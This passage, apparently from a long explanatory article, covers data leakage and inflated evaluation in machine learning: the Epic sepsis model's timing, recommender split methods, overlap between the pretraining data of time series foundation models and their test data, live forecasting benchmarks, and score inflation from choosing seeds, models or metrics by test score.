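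Roth deliberately inserted the errors into tables that come mainly from public benchmarks, so accidental leaks in company or hospital data may be larger. Roth also develops software for preventing such errors. Even the correct version uses random folds, which can hide the effects of time, as Roth's separate temporal experiment showed. Choosing models or random seeds by their test scores, which a later section covers, inflated the AUC more than target encoding did.

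### The Epic sepsis model

In a hospital, a value can pass the timing test and still make a model look more useful than it is. Epic, a company that makes software for patient records, sells hospitals a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. If a doctor suspects sepsis and orders a blood culture at 11:00, a prediction at noon can legitimately use that order because it is already in the record. But the prediction may only repeat what the doctor already suspects. Early treatment saves lives, and to prompt it, the prediction has to come before the doctor acts.

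Epic reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model, but a study of nearly 40,000 hospital stays found 0.63, according to Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. When Epic developed the model, it defined the start of sepsis as the time a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The study used a definition closer to that of US health agencies and removed alerts that came after a clinician had intervened.

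In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) examined timing more closely, using 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, 3,766 of which involved sepsis. The model updates its risk score every 20 minutes, and the researchers used the highest score from each stay. They counted antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures and lactate tests as signs that a clinician had recognised sepsis.

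| Scores included | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Until the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Until the criteria or the first sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Before treatment began, the model did slightly worse than guessing. In 85% of sepsis cases, signs of treatment appeared before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, so a prediction made before that point was often still too late to give clinicians new information. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* surveyed 153 clinicians using descriptions of eight real cases. On average, the clinicians would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patients met a widely used definition of sepsis.

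Jenna Wiens, one of Kamran's co-authors, suspects that the model's inputs contain signs of clinicians' suspicions, according to Michigan Engineering's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (2024). The fall from 0.62 to 0.47 fits this explanation but does not prove it, because predicting sepsis earlier is harder even without leakage. The patient may be less ill, and the record contains less information. Kamran and colleagues found significantly fewer clinical orders in the record at the first sign of treatment than when patients met the criteria.

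Using the highest score from each stay can also inflate the AUC, because longer stays have more scores. Patients with sepsis stayed a median of 268 hours and other patients 86 hours, which gives about 804 and 258 scores at three scores an hour. If every score were an independent random number, the longer stay would have the higher maximum in 804/(804 + 258), or 76%, of comparisons, so a useless model would have an AUC of 0.76.

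The bias reverses when scores count only until the patient meets the sepsis criteria. Patients with sepsis met them a median of 5 hours after admission, so they have about 15 scores, while patients without sepsis can have scores from their whole stay. Real scores change gradually, so both effects are much smaller than in this example, but they would still make 0.87 too high and 0.62 too low as measures of how well the model recognises sepsis.

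*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports that many other evaluations of sepsis models also use each patient's highest score. It puts the AUCs from outside tests of Epic's first model at 0.47 to 0.83. Differences between hospitals also affect results. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026), the AUC of a newer version ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across four US health systems, and only a small share of its alerts were correct.

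*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found that outside tests gave lower scores than Epic did across the company's prediction tools, which include models for readmission and missed appointments as well as sepsis. Doctors' suspicions of sepsis cannot explain the lower scores of the readmission and missed-appointment models.

In *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* (Becker's Hospital Review), an Epic spokesperson responded to Kamran and colleagues' results by citing patient studies. The spokesperson said that hospitals using the model in other ways had reduced the odds of death from sepsis by 44% and given antibiotics about 40 minutes sooner. A model with a poor average score could still help if its alerts lead staff to treat some patients sooner. But such studies measure the effect of the whole programme, including any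 changes in how staff work, and do not show whether the model recognises sepsis before clinicians do.

### How to find a leak

An implausibly good score is often the first sign of a leak. A widely cited study reported 99.01% accuracy on Roy's table of telephone customers. Roy found 18 combinations of features that occur with both outcomes, so a model that makes one error on each would be right at most 99.74% of the time. A score so close to this limit deserves investigation, although Roy did not reproduce the study and does not attribute its result to leakage. Looking for high scores is little help when a leak raises an AUC from 0.62 to 0.66, because the result still looks ordinary.

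One test for leakage is to retrain the model without a suspicious column. A large drop in the score shows that the column matters, but a legitimate feature can matter just as much. A small drop doesn't rule out a leak, because other columns may contain the same information. When Roy removed the total amount each customer had paid, accuracy fell by only 0.18 percentage points, because the monthly charge multiplied by the number of months gives almost the same figure. That column was not a leak, but if two leaked columns contained the same information, removing only one of them could also barely change the score.

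*bioLeak* (Korkmaz, 2026) describes an R package that checks for duplicates, features closely tied to the outcome, and laboratory batches or studies that are unevenly spread across the folds. The package can also refit the model after shuffling the outcomes, to check whether the score falls to the level of guessing.

In one of Korkmaz's examples, a model had an AUC of 0.54 on 40 simulated patients with three measurements each. Adding each patient's average outcome as a feature raised the AUC to 0.92, even though the split kept every patient's records together.

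Each of these checks has gaps. The results of a duplicate search depend on how similar two rows must be to count as duplicates. A scan of single features can miss a leak that needs two columns, such as a taxi fare and a total that includes the tip. Shuffling the outcomes can expose feature selection on the full data if the analyst repeats the selection after each shuffle. It would not expose the overwritten credit score, because shuffling breaks the link between score and default whether or not that link is legitimate.

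Other tools analyse the code instead of the data. Roth cites one by Urban, Subotić and Drobnjaković (2025) that follows training and test data through a program. 93% of its warnings are correct (its precision), but this figure does not measure how many leaks it misses. Code analysis also cannot find a leak that was already in the data file. For example, checking Wang's code alone could not have revealed how Muchlinski and colleagues had imputed the data.

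For scientific papers, Kapoor and Narayanan propose a 21-question form in which researchers have to justify their features, their test set and the separation between training and test data. The form makes false claims easier to challenge, but nobody can verify the answers without the code and data.

A company with a live model can check for leaks more directly by saving the exact inputs the model receives for each prediction, rebuilding the same rows from its archive a few months later, and comparing the two. For the loan from March 2024, the saved credit score would be 690 and the rebuilt one 540. The comparison would not flag the blood culture, which has the same value in both versions, so someone has to judge that feature by knowing why doctors order the test.

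## Future information that arrives through other users and other series

Even if a feature passes every date check, the model can still contain later information because it also learned from other people's records. Suppose an outdoor shop starts selling camping stoves in March and records these purchases by two customers, Ana and Ben.

| Date | Customer | Purchase |
|---|---|---|
| 2 March | Ana | Tent |
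| 9 March | Ana | Stove |
| 4 June | Ben | Tent |
| 11 June | Ben | Stove |
| 20 June | Ben | Lamp |

To test a recommender, an analyst hides each customer's last purchase and trains on the rest. The training data then contains Ana's tent and Ben's tent and stove. From Ben's purchases, the model learns that a stove tends to follow a tent, and it correctly predicts Ana's hidden stove. Ana's own purchases are in the right order, because she bought the tent before the stove. But the shop would have had to make this prediction on 8 March, when it could not have learned the pattern from Ben, who bought nothing until June.

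Suppose the analyst instead uses one cutoff date, 31 May, for everyone. The model then trains on both of Ana's purchases and can use the same pattern to predict Ben's, this time having learned it from the past. When it predicts Ben's stove, it can also take his tent as an input, because a live system would have recorded the tent by 11 June. The analyst only has to avoid fitting the model to purchases made after the cutoff.

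One time series can leak future information about another in the same way. A model trained on a city's bus passenger numbers for all of 2024 can learn when that year's strikes and festivals took place. This gives it an unfair advantage in forecasting metro passenger numbers for 2024, even if its metro data stop in December 2023. A real forecaster could use only the bus numbers recorded before the forecast was made.

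### Leave-one-out and one cutoff for everyone

A leave-one-out split hides each user's last action for testing, while a global temporal split uses one cutoff date for all users. Let t(u, k) be the date of user u's k-th action, and let n_u be the user's total number of actions. Leave-one-out trains on every action with k < n_u, whatever its date. A global temporal split with cutoff c trains on every action with t(u, k) ≤ c. Leave-one-out therefore guarantees only that each user's training actions come before their own test action.

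In *Time to Split*, Gusak, Volodkevich and colleagues (2025) examined 75 papers on sequential recommenders, which predict a user's next action from the order of earlier ones. The papers came from three leading conferences between 2022 and 2024. Of these, 58 (77.3%) used leave-one-out, and only five combined a global cutoff with predicting the next action. A larger survey, *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems*, found a similar share, with leave-one-out in time order accounting for 75% of paper-dataset pairs in sequential recommendation. The method is convenient because it puts every user in the test set and does not require choosing a date.

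*SplitLight* (Volodkevich, Anikin and colleagues, 2026) presents a toolkit that measures how far training and test periods overlap. With leave-one-out, the overlap was almost 100%. In Diginetica, a dataset of clicks in online shops, 89% of the hidden actions were exposed to leakage, though this figure doesn't measure how much the leakage affected the results. People click on a popular product all year round, so the training data nearly always includes later clicks on it, whether or not they help the model.

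The toolkit's creators also trained SASRec, a widely used sequential recommender, under both splits. They evaluated it with NDCG@10, which scores the hidden item by its position in the model's top ten. An item in position r scores 1/log₂(r + 1), which is 1 for first place, 0.63 for second and 0.29 for tenth. An item outside the top ten scores 0.

| Dataset | Leave-one-out | Global temporal split |
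|---|---|---|
| Amazon Beauty (product reviews) | 0.057 | 0.035 |
| Diginetica (shop clicks) | 0.166 | 0.144 |
| Dressipi (fashion clicks) | 0.132 | 0.134 |
| MovieLens-1M (film ratings) | 0.186 | 0.091 |
| MovieLens-20M (film ratings) | 0.160 | 0.084 |
| Zvuk (music streaming) | 0.259 | 0.153 |

Scores were much lower with a global cutoff on four of the six datasets. On Dressipi, where most people visit for only a few minutes, the score hardly changed. Leakage is only one possible reason for the lower scores, because the two splits also test different users, in different periods, after training on different amounts of data.

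Timing carries useful information in some of these applications. Ploshkin, Baikalov and colleagues (2025) released *Yambda-5B*, a dataset of 4.79 billion actions by a million users of the streaming service Yandex Music. On a small version of the data, recommending the most popular tracks to everyone gave an NDCG@10 of 0.019, and giving more weight to recent listening raised it to 0.026. A model trained on other people's later listening can learn about changes in taste before they happen.

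Even the order of a single user's actions can be unreliable. In MovieLens-1M, more than half of the ratings have the same timestamp as another rating by the same user. When Volodkevich and colleagues shuffled these ties, the leave-one-out score fell from 0.186 to 0.169. They suspect that the file's original order is partly artificial, which would let a model predict that order in addition to users' taste. Shuffling had no such effect with the global cutoff.

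### What a global cutoff costs

Gusak and colleagues compared the splits on eight datasets. For the global split, they set the cutoff so that the latest 10% of actions came after it.

| Dataset | Users | Share of users in the test | Length of the test period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Beauty | 22,363 | 27% | 71 days |
| Amazon Sports | 35,598 | 29% | 88 days |
| BeerAdvocate (beer reviews) | 14,635 | 35% | 183 days |
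| MovieLens-1M | 6,040 | 20% | 790 days |
| MovieLens-20M | 138,493 | 13% | 1,100 days |
| Diginetica | 61,279 | 10% | 9 days |
| YooChoose (shop clicks) | 335,203 | 10% | 17 days |
| Zvuk | 19,267 | 44% | 8 days |

Testing fewer users makes the score less certain. If users vary equally under both splits, testing 10% of them instead of all of them makes the standard error about 3.2 times as large. Diginetica still has more than 6,000 test users, which is enough for many comparisons, but MovieLens-1M has only about 1,200.

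MovieLens-1M also shows why a fixed percentage is a poor way to choose the cutoff date. Most of its ratings come from the early months, so the latest 10% cover 76% of the period. That is more than two years, and nobody would leave a recommender that long without retraining. A later cutoff shortens the test period but leaves fewer test users. For Amazon Beauty, keeping only the latest 2.5% of actions cuts the test period from 71 days to 19 and the number of test users from about 6,100 to 1,900. Gusak and colleagues recommend choosing datasets and dates that balance test length against the number of users, and single out Zvuk and Diginetica, which give roughly a week of testing with thousands of users.

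After a global cutoff, people also click on products that did not exist during training, and a model that learns a separate representation for each product cannot recommend them. In SplitLight's analysis of Diginetica, such products made up 34% of test actions overall, rising from about 20% at the start of the test period to 40% at the end. The share was only 1.5% in the paper's training experiments, probably because the researchers had first removed rare products and short histories.

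Many researchers remove test items that never appear in the training data, which makes the test easier than real use. On Dressipi, keeping these items lowered SASRec's NDCG@10 from 0.134 to 0.097. Leave-one-out splits produce almost no unseen items, but only because other users' later actions put the new items in the training data.

Ploshkin and colleagues designed a global split to resemble a working system. They train on 300 days, skip 30 minutes to imitate the delay before a new model goes live, and test on one day. They drop users with no history when the test begins and freeze everyone else's history at that point, although a live service would update it within tens of seconds. Their test therefore suits a system that refreshes once a day and probably underestimates the performance of one that reacts to each song.

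### Choosing the action to predict

A global cutoff leaves most test users with several later actions, so the analyst has to decide which ones the model should predict. Gusak and colleagues used the "successive" target as their reference because they considered it the closest to live use. The model predicts each later action in turn and can use all of that user's earlier actions. They trained three kinds of sequential recommender, each with about a hundred combinations of settings, and measured how well other tests reproduced the ranking that the successive target gave.

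| Test | Kendall's tau with the successive target |
|---|---|
| Global cutoff, one random later action | 0.91 |
| Global cutoff, last action | 0.83 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.71 |
| Global cutoff, first later action | 0.62 |
| Global cutoff, all later actions as one set | 0.43 |

If there are no ties, a tau of 0.71 means 14.5% of pairs change order, compared with 8.5% for the last action and 4.5% for a random action. A cutoff date does not guarantee a good test, since two of the global tests agreed with the reference less than leave-one-out did.

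The first action after the cutoff is unusual because it often begins a new visit. On Zvuk, the median gap between a user's actions is 14 seconds, but the median gap before this first action is four days. Predicting what someone will play after four days away differs from predicting the next song in a session. Treating all later actions as one set also changes the task, because the model no longer receives the actions between the cutoff and the one it is predicting.

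These correlations probably exaggerate how unreliable leave-one-out is. The global tests score the same trained models on different actions, while leave-one-out requires models trained on different data, so some of the disagreement comes from randomness in training. The random target also draws from the actions that make up the reference, which makes high agreement likely. Nobody checked the reference against a live test.

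The practical effect also depends on whether a reader is choosing a kind of model or a model's settings. When Gusak and colleagues compared only the best version of each kind of model, leave-one-out gave nearly the same order as the successive, last and random targets. A paper that uses leave-one-out may therefore still be right about which kind of model is best, even if its scores are too high, but it is a less reliable guide to settings.

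### Validation before the cutoff

The analyst also needs validation data from before the cutoff. Gusak and colleagues compared using a second, earlier cutoff date with two alternatives, hiding each user's last action before the test period or setting aside the full earlier histories of some randomly chosen users. Both alternatives let later information into the validation scores but not into the final test.

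Validating on data after a second cutoff date predicted the test ranking slightly better than the other methods. With the successive target in both validation and test, the correlation between the validation and test rankings (Kendall's tau) was 0.83. It was 0.82 when validation used each user's last action and 0.80 when it used separate users. Validating on only the last action after the second cutoff also gave 0.82, so analysts can use this shortcut to save computing time.

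However, a second cutoff keeps the newest actions out of training, which creates the same lag that Cai and Ye found on TabReD. Gusak and colleagues recommend retraining the chosen model on the combined training and validation data. For SASRec on Amazon Beauty, this raised NDCG@10 from 0.022 to 0.040. The version validated on separate users scored 0.040 without retraining, because it had already trained on other users' recent actions. But on Diginetica, retraining lowered the score from 0.147 to 0.129 for the model validated on each user's last action.

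### Forecasting models pretrained on the test data

A recommender's developer can choose a new cutoff and retrain the model. A time series foundation model is pretrained on a large collection of series and then forecasts new ones without further fitting. People who test such a model can rarely retrain it with a new cutoff, so they have to accept whatever data it has already learned from.

In *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*, Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025) traced the data behind 22 of these models. They identified 401 datasets and recorded whether each model's developers had used them for pretraining, fine-tuning or only testing. Just 6% of the datasets, about 24, had not been used to train any of the models, so only those could support a fair comparison of all 22.

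This can happen even if no team makes a mistake. Lag-Llama and Timer were pretrained on a dataset of Australian electricity demand that was held out for testing Chronos and TimesFM. Each team can report honest results on its own test data, but a later benchmark that runs all four models on this dataset gives Lag-Llama and Timer an advantage.

Overlap is also hard to find because different collections may list the same dataset under different names or in different units. One electricity dataset is called "Electricity" in two collections and "ECL" in another, and one copy of the Australian data has every value divided by 1,000. Meyer and colleagues therefore advise comparing the numbers themselves.

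The size of a model's error does not reliably reveal overlap either. According to *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a low error may only mean that a series is smooth or that the model generalises well.

### How much direct overlap lowers the error

Meyer and colleagues report an experiment by Aksu and colleagues, who created the GIFT-Eval benchmark. The experiment compared a published version of the model Moirai, whose pretraining data included 0.1% of the benchmark's test data, with a version trained on a new collection that had no overlap. The version with the overlap had a mean absolute percentage error 8 percentage points lower on short forecasts, 15 points lower on medium ones and 29 points lower on long ones. The advantage grew with model size, from 4 points for the smallest model to 34 for the largest.

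These figures do not isolate the effect of the overlap, because the two versions were trained on different collections, which may also have differed in quality or variety. Meyer and colleagues' results also seem to contain a copying error, because the same six pairs of figures appear under two traffic datasets. Counting them once lowers the largest model's average advantage only from 34 to 32 points. One comparison, with errors of 0.49 and 1.69, has a larger effect, accounting for over a quarter of the 34 points.

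Other documented cases are weaker evidence still, because they compare different models. In one study of Spanish energy data, Chronos, whose pretraining data included the test dataset, had an error of 4.9%, compared with 8.1% for the best model that was not pretrained. Chronos might have won without the overlap. Another benchmark is more informative because only three of its datasets overlapped with some models' pretraining data. The best pretrained model led by 0.3% to 14% on the other datasets, but by far more on those three.

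### Indirect overlap through related series

Even with every copy of the test data removed, a training set can still contain other series that moved with it. In early 2020, the COVID-19 pandemic caused stock markets worldwide to fall together. A model trained on Germany's DAX index through that year has learned the shape of the crash, so it can reproduce that shape when tested on the American S&P 500 for the same months.

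An experiment on public transport in Madrid by Rodrigo and Ortiz (2024) shows how large the effect can be. They withheld all data on metro passengers and trained a model on bus, road and train traffic. When the training data stopped before the test period, the average error on the metro was 439. When the training data ran to the end of the test period, the error was 248, or 43% lower. Only the end date changed, so the comparison is fairly well controlled, although the later date also gave the model more data. But nearly all the training series were closely related to the metro, which is far from typical of a large pretraining collection.

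Meyer and colleagues tested a more diluted leak by training a small transformer, a type of neural network, on 484 series, only seven of them stock indices. They used it to predict the S&P 500 in 2020. One version was trained on index data ending in December 2019, the other on index data ending in December 2020. Up to 1 May 2020, the version with later data had a lower average error (190 against 217) and did better in eight of ten runs with different random seeds. After that date, the average errors were almost the same (109 and 108).

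When runs with the same seed are paired, the 95% confidence interval for the early difference is about 4 to 50, so chance in training alone probably does not explain the difference. But the leak was not the only difference between the versions. To keep the amount of data equal, the researchers used indices from 2015 to 2019 for one version and from 2016 to 2020 for the other. They also tuned the second version's settings on index data from the second half of 2020, which is inside the test period. All the runs also cover only one index and one crash.

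The advantage also vanished after 1 May, which is a little surprising because the version with later data had been trained on other markets' recovery too. Meyer and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how much indirect overlap improves the scores of full-size pretrained models. They expect larger models to be more susceptible, but the experiment did not test this.

### Why cutting each series at a date does not help

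Suppose a benchmark gives a pretrained model metro data up to December 2023 and scores its forecast for January 2024. The split is correct for the metro series, but the model may have already learned from January 2024 bus traffic in pretraining. Moving the cutoff within the metro series, or adding a gap as in purging and embargo, changes only the data the analyst supplies and can't remove what the model has already learned.

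A cutoff based on all the pretraining data does help. If the newest observation that any of the compared models trained on is from June 2025, the test has to begin after June 2025 for every series and every model. Meyer and colleagues argue that the test should adapt to the models in this way, because a fixed date for everyone would stop developers from using recent data. But outsiders have to trust the developers' account of when their data end. A model's public release date is a safer limit, since its training must have finished by then.

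Test data that stay private can't overlap directly with the training data, but they can still overlap indirectly. A company's unpublished sales from 2020 fell and rose with the pandemic, whose effects also appear in public series from that year. Private test data therefore also need to be from a later period than the training data.

The most demanding option is to collect forecasts before the outcomes exist and score them afterwards. *Zero-shot time-series foundation models against the Khepri v1.5 baselines* (2026) explains how this differs from testing on data from after a model's release. The researchers forecast the carbon intensity of Nordic electricity over 96 hours. Their main test covers only hours after the pretrained models were released, so the models cannot have trained on that data, but the researchers produced the forecasts once the outcomes were known. In such a test, researchers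 could still adjust their methods to the results, although preregistration, which means publicly committing to a plan in advance, makes this harder. The researchers also keep a log of forecasts that a scheduled program issues a few hours after each starting point, while most of the 96 hours still lie ahead.

### Live forecasting benchmarks

*TS-Arena* (2025) sets a stricter deadline. The platform runs repeated forecasting rounds on electricity demand, generation and prices in Europe and the United States. At the start of a round, each model receives the latest 1,000 observations of every series. It must submit its forecast before the next observation arrives, about 15 minutes or an hour later, depending on the series. The forecasts cover one or three days, and the platform scores them once the outcomes are known. It also stores the data as they stood at each moment, so later corrections cannot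 enter a past test unnoticed.

The guarantee holds only if nobody has already published the outcome elsewhere. For example, an auction sets day-ahead electricity prices before the day they apply to, so a round has to start from the last published price, not the current hour.

TS-Arena ranks models with Elo ratings and compares two models only in rounds that both entered. After a year of operation, its creators report that established models have stable ratings and that newcomers can be competitive immediately. The confidence intervals come from replaying the same rounds in 500 random orders, so they reflect how much the order matters but not how different next year's rounds might be.

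*Impermanent* (2026) applies the same principle to activity on the software platform GitHub, such as the number of new pull requests. *LiveHouse-TS* (Wen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of subjects, with 17 datasets on topics including weather, river levels, bicycle hire and finance. Its published results for June 2026 cover the ten datasets that had no gaps. The table gives each model's average rank among 12 entries, so lower is better. RMSE scores a single predicted value. CRPS, the continuous ranked probability score, evaluates the full range of outcomes a model predicts and how likely each is, and equals the absolute error if the model gives only one value.

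| Model | Average rank by RMSE | Average rank by CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| Moirai-2.0 | 4.70 | 2.30 |
| Toto-1.0 | 10.70 | 2.95 |
| Sundial | 6.40 | 3.15 |
| Chronos-Bolt | 7.10 | 3.90 |
| TabPFN-TS | 5.80 | 4.70 |
| TiRex | 4.00 | 7.05 |
| Chronos-2 | 3.80 | 7.25 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 3.30 | 9.20 |
| ARIMA (best classical model) | 7.45 | 8.70 |

Most pretrained models beat the classical ones on data that could not have been in their pretraining sets, so their ability to forecast new series does not come only from overlap between pretraining and test data. But Toto-1.0 ranked last by RMSE, and TimesFM-2.5 did worse than ARIMA by CRPS.

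The ranking by CRPS was almost the reverse of that on three fixed benchmarks, where Chronos-2 came first, followed by TiRex and TimesFM-2.5, with Chronos-Bolt and Sundial near the bottom. Wen and colleagues attribute the reversal to changing conditions and poorly calibrated ranges. They do not claim that the three leaders had trained on the fixed benchmarks' test data, and those models' good RMSE ranks also count against memorisation alone as the explanation.

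The June ranking may not be reliable enough to need such an explanation. In four weekly CRPS rankings starting at the end of June, first place alternated among Chronos-2, TiRex, TimesFM-2.5 and TabPFN-TS, three of which had been the worst pretrained models in the June results. Either the order changed almost completely within weeks or the two analyses measured different things. A fault in how the benchmark collected some models' ranges could also produce poor CRPS ranks alongside good RMSE ranks, because the benchmark treats a model without a range as if it had predicted a single value with certainty.

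Live tests can also leak future information if models look things up. *LEAF* (Tan, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) tests language models on forecasting questions together with news and other text that AI agents collect. A search can return an article from after the forecast date, or an older page that someone has since updated. The benchmark was built to prevent such leakage, and in an audit of 500 tasks by 47 specialists, the researchers' cross-checking reduced it from 8.6% to 1.6%.

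A live benchmark also has to keep running to stay useful. Once it publishes a round's outcomes, developers can train their next models on them, and the round becomes ordinary historical test data. Wen and colleagues therefore score a model only on outcomes from after it joined, so a new model has no record until those outcomes arrive.

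## How far a reported score or ranking can be trusted

Even if no later information leaks into a test, the reported score can be too high, because researchers often test several models and report the best one. Suppose ten models all have a true AUC of 0.80, and each test estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.02. The highest of the ten estimates will be, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the true value, or about 0.80 + 1.54 × 0.02 = 0.83. On new test records, the winning model would score 0.80 on average.

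This inflation grows slowly with the number of models, averaging 0.011 for two models, 0.031 for ten and 0.050 for a hundred. It is smaller when all the models are tested on the same records, because a record that is hard for one model is usually hard for the others. If the errors of any two models have a correlation of 0.75, most of the error raises or lowers all the scores together, and the inflation for ten models halves to 0.015.

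If the models differ in true AUC, picking the highest score also tends to pick a better model. Suppose the true AUCs have a standard deviation of 0.02, the same as the measurement error. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of √(0.02² + 0.02²) = 0.028, and the best of ten lies about 0.044 above the average. Half of the variance in the scores comes from true differences between the models, so about 0.022 of that lead is real and the rest is luck. The analyst was right to pick this model but needs new data to measure how good it is.

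### Choosing by test score

Roth measured this effect on the same 2,047 tables as the other leakage experiments. The candidates were 19 versions of random forests, logistic regression and decision trees. The leaky procedure drew k of them at random and reported the one with the highest test score, while the clean procedure picked one version at random.

| Versions compared (k) | Mean change in AUC |
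|---|---|
| 1 | −0.021 |
| 2 | −0.002 |
| 5 | +0.022 |
| 10 | +0.040 |
| 19 | +0.044 |

With ten versions, the leaky score was higher on 92% of the tables. Part of the gain is real, because the clean procedure often picks a poor version. The change at k = 1 is odd, because with only one version to choose from it should be zero. Roth attributes it to noisier test scores, but noise should raise a score as often as it lowers it. The two procedures probably differ in some other way, so 0.040 is only a rough estimate.

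The gain of 0.013 that Roth reports from choosing the best of several algorithms can't come from that choice, because it was the same with one algorithm as with eleven.

### Picking the best random seed

The random seed determines, for example, which rows each tree in a random forest learns from. If a researcher trains the same model with ten seeds and reports the highest score, the gain from choosing that seed is almost entirely luck.

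Roth's paper gives two different figures for the gain from choosing the best of ten seeds. The average gain was 0.045 in one experiment, while in another the gain was 0.016 for random forests and zero for logistic regression, whose result did not depend on the seed. The paper does not explain the difference. Roth's web summary of the study, *Which leakage types actually matter?* (2026), gives a gain of 0.08 for the best of 100 seeds, but the paper gives 0.026 for random forests.

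The smaller figures are more plausible for random forests. They rise from 0.012 with five seeds to 0.016 with ten and 0.026 with 100, which almost exactly matches the expected gain from picking the highest of that many random scores with a standard deviation of about 0.0105. A gain of 0.045 from ten seeds would need a standard deviation of 0.029. Roth separately found a median standard deviation between seeds of only 0.0027 for random forests, although scores on small tables can vary much more. The seeds behind the 0.045 figure may also have changed how the data were split, but the paper doesn't report this.

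Even small variation between seeds can change the outcome of a close comparison. In the same check, changing the seed reversed which algorithm appeared better about 10% of the time.

### Separating luck from real differences

Roth used the seed results to estimate how much of the gain from choosing by test score is luck. All seeds of one model should have the same expected AUC, so the gain from picking the best seed comes from luck alone. Subtracting it from the gain from choosing between models should leave the part that reflects real differences. Roth repeated both experiments on samples of different sizes.

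| Rows | Gain from choosing a model | Gain from choosing a seed | Share attributed to luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.126 | 0.152 | 95% |
| 1,000 | 0.050 | 0.059 | 94% |
| 2,000 | 0.053 | 0.059 | 88% |
| 5,000 | 0.036 | 0.007 | 16% |
| 10,000 | 0.039 | 0.005 | 10% |
| 100,000 | 0.035 | 0.003 | 8% |

A random forest's measured gain over logistic regression is mostly luck on small tables but mostly real on large ones, because random forests often do perform better and more data does not remove their lead.

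The exact shares are less reliable than this general pattern. Up to 2,000 rows, the gain from seeds is larger than the whole gain from choosing a model, so subtracting it would give a negative value for real differences. The seed gain also falls suspiciously fast between 2,000 and 5,000 rows, from 0.059 to 0.007. Random error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, which would reduce the gain only to about 0.037. The results up to 2,000 rows come from about 239 tables and those for 5,000 rows from 151, so the change may partly reflect the different tables. This makes 5,000 rows an unreliable threshold above which to assume that picking seeds is harmless.

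Tuning can inflate a score in the same way if a researcher reports the cross-validation score used to choose the settings. *A Grammar of Machine Learning Workflows* (Roth, 2026) describes a 2006 experiment in which Varma and Simon randomly assigned outcomes to 40 records, so every model's true error rate was 50%. After tuning, the best cross-validation error was only 38% to 42%. Nested cross-validation reduced this bias from 8–12 percentage points to 4 or less.

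### Why cross-validation intervals are too narrow

Many papers estimate the uncertainty of a score from how much it varies between folds. Suppose five folds give AUCs of 0.81, 0.84, 0.79, 0.86 and 0.80, with a mean of 0.82 and a standard deviation of 0.029. The usual formula divides the standard deviation by √5 to get a standard error of 0.013. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the mean, from 0.79 to 0.85.

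Dividing by √5 is correct only if the five scores are independent. In five-fold cross-validation, any two training sets have three of their four folds in common, so one unusual group of records can affect several models. Suppose that fold scores have variance σ² and that any two have correlation ρ. The variance of their average is

σ²(1 + 4ρ)/5,

but the usual formula gives, on average,

σ²(1 − ρ)/5.

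Correlation between the fold scores makes their average less certain and also makes the scores look more alike, so the formula understates the standard error. If the correlation ρ is 0.27, the true standard error is 1.7 times the calculated one, which is about the size of the error Roth estimates. The five scores are not enough to estimate ρ, and Bengio and Grandvalet proved in 2004 that no unbiased estimate of the average's variance exists.

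To test such intervals, Roth set aside half of each table, ran cross-validation on the other half and checked whether the interval contained the AUC on the held-out half. Nominal 95% intervals contained it only about 55% of the time. Replacing the multiplier 1.96 with 2.78, which allows for estimating the standard deviation from just five scores, raised this coverage to 70%. Coverage was no better for larger tables than for small ones.

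The 55% coverage figure makes the intervals look worse than they are, because the AUC on the held-out half is also an estimate from a limited sample. If its error is independent of the cross-validation error and equally large, even a perfect 95% interval for the true AUC would contain the held-out value only about 83% of the time. Using the normal multiplier of 1.96 with five independent folds would lower that to about 76%. The gap between 76% and 55% is a better measure of the harm from treating dependent folds as independent than the gap between 95% and 55%.

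Roth recommends using the standard deviation of the fold scores without dividing it by √5. In the example, this gives an interval of 0.76 to 0.88. Intervals calculated this way contained the held-out value about 87% of the time, compared with 57% to 61% for the usual intervals in the same runs. Since a perfect interval might reach only 83%, these may be slightly too wide.

Another method, which repeated cross-validation on tables made by drawing rows at random from the original with replacement, did much worse. Its intervals contained the held-out value only 22% of the time for decision trees. Roth attributes this to the instability of trees. Leakage is another possible cause, because drawing with replacement duplicates rows, and copies of the same row can land in both training and test folds. Decision trees were especially sensitive to duplicates in Roth's other experiments.

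### When the choice of metric changes the winner

Roth also compared logistic regression with a random forest on 100 tables using six measures: AUC, accuracy, F1, the Matthews correlation coefficient, precision (the share of positive predictions that are correct) and recall (the share of positive cases that a model catches). On 31% of the tables, which model scored higher depended on the measure.

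Some of these reversals are unsurprising, because a model that flags more cases usually has higher recall and lower precision. Suppose Bob tests two fraud models on 1,000 payments, 100 of them fraudulent.

| | Cautious model | Sensitive model |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms | 80 | 150 |
| Frauds caught | 72 | 90 |
| Precision | 90% | 60% |
| Recall | 72% | 90% |
| F1 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Accuracy | 96.4% | 93.0% |

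The cautious model has higher precision, F1 and accuracy. It misses 28 frauds and raises 8 false alarms, while the sensitive model misses 10 and raises 60. If a missed fraud costs 20 times as much as a false alarm, the cautious model's errors cost 568 units and the sensitive model's cost 260. Bob should therefore choose the measure based on these costs before he sees the results. If he calculates all six measures and reports the one that looks best, he inflates his result much as someone does by picking the best seed.

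### How tuning changed the TabZilla ranking

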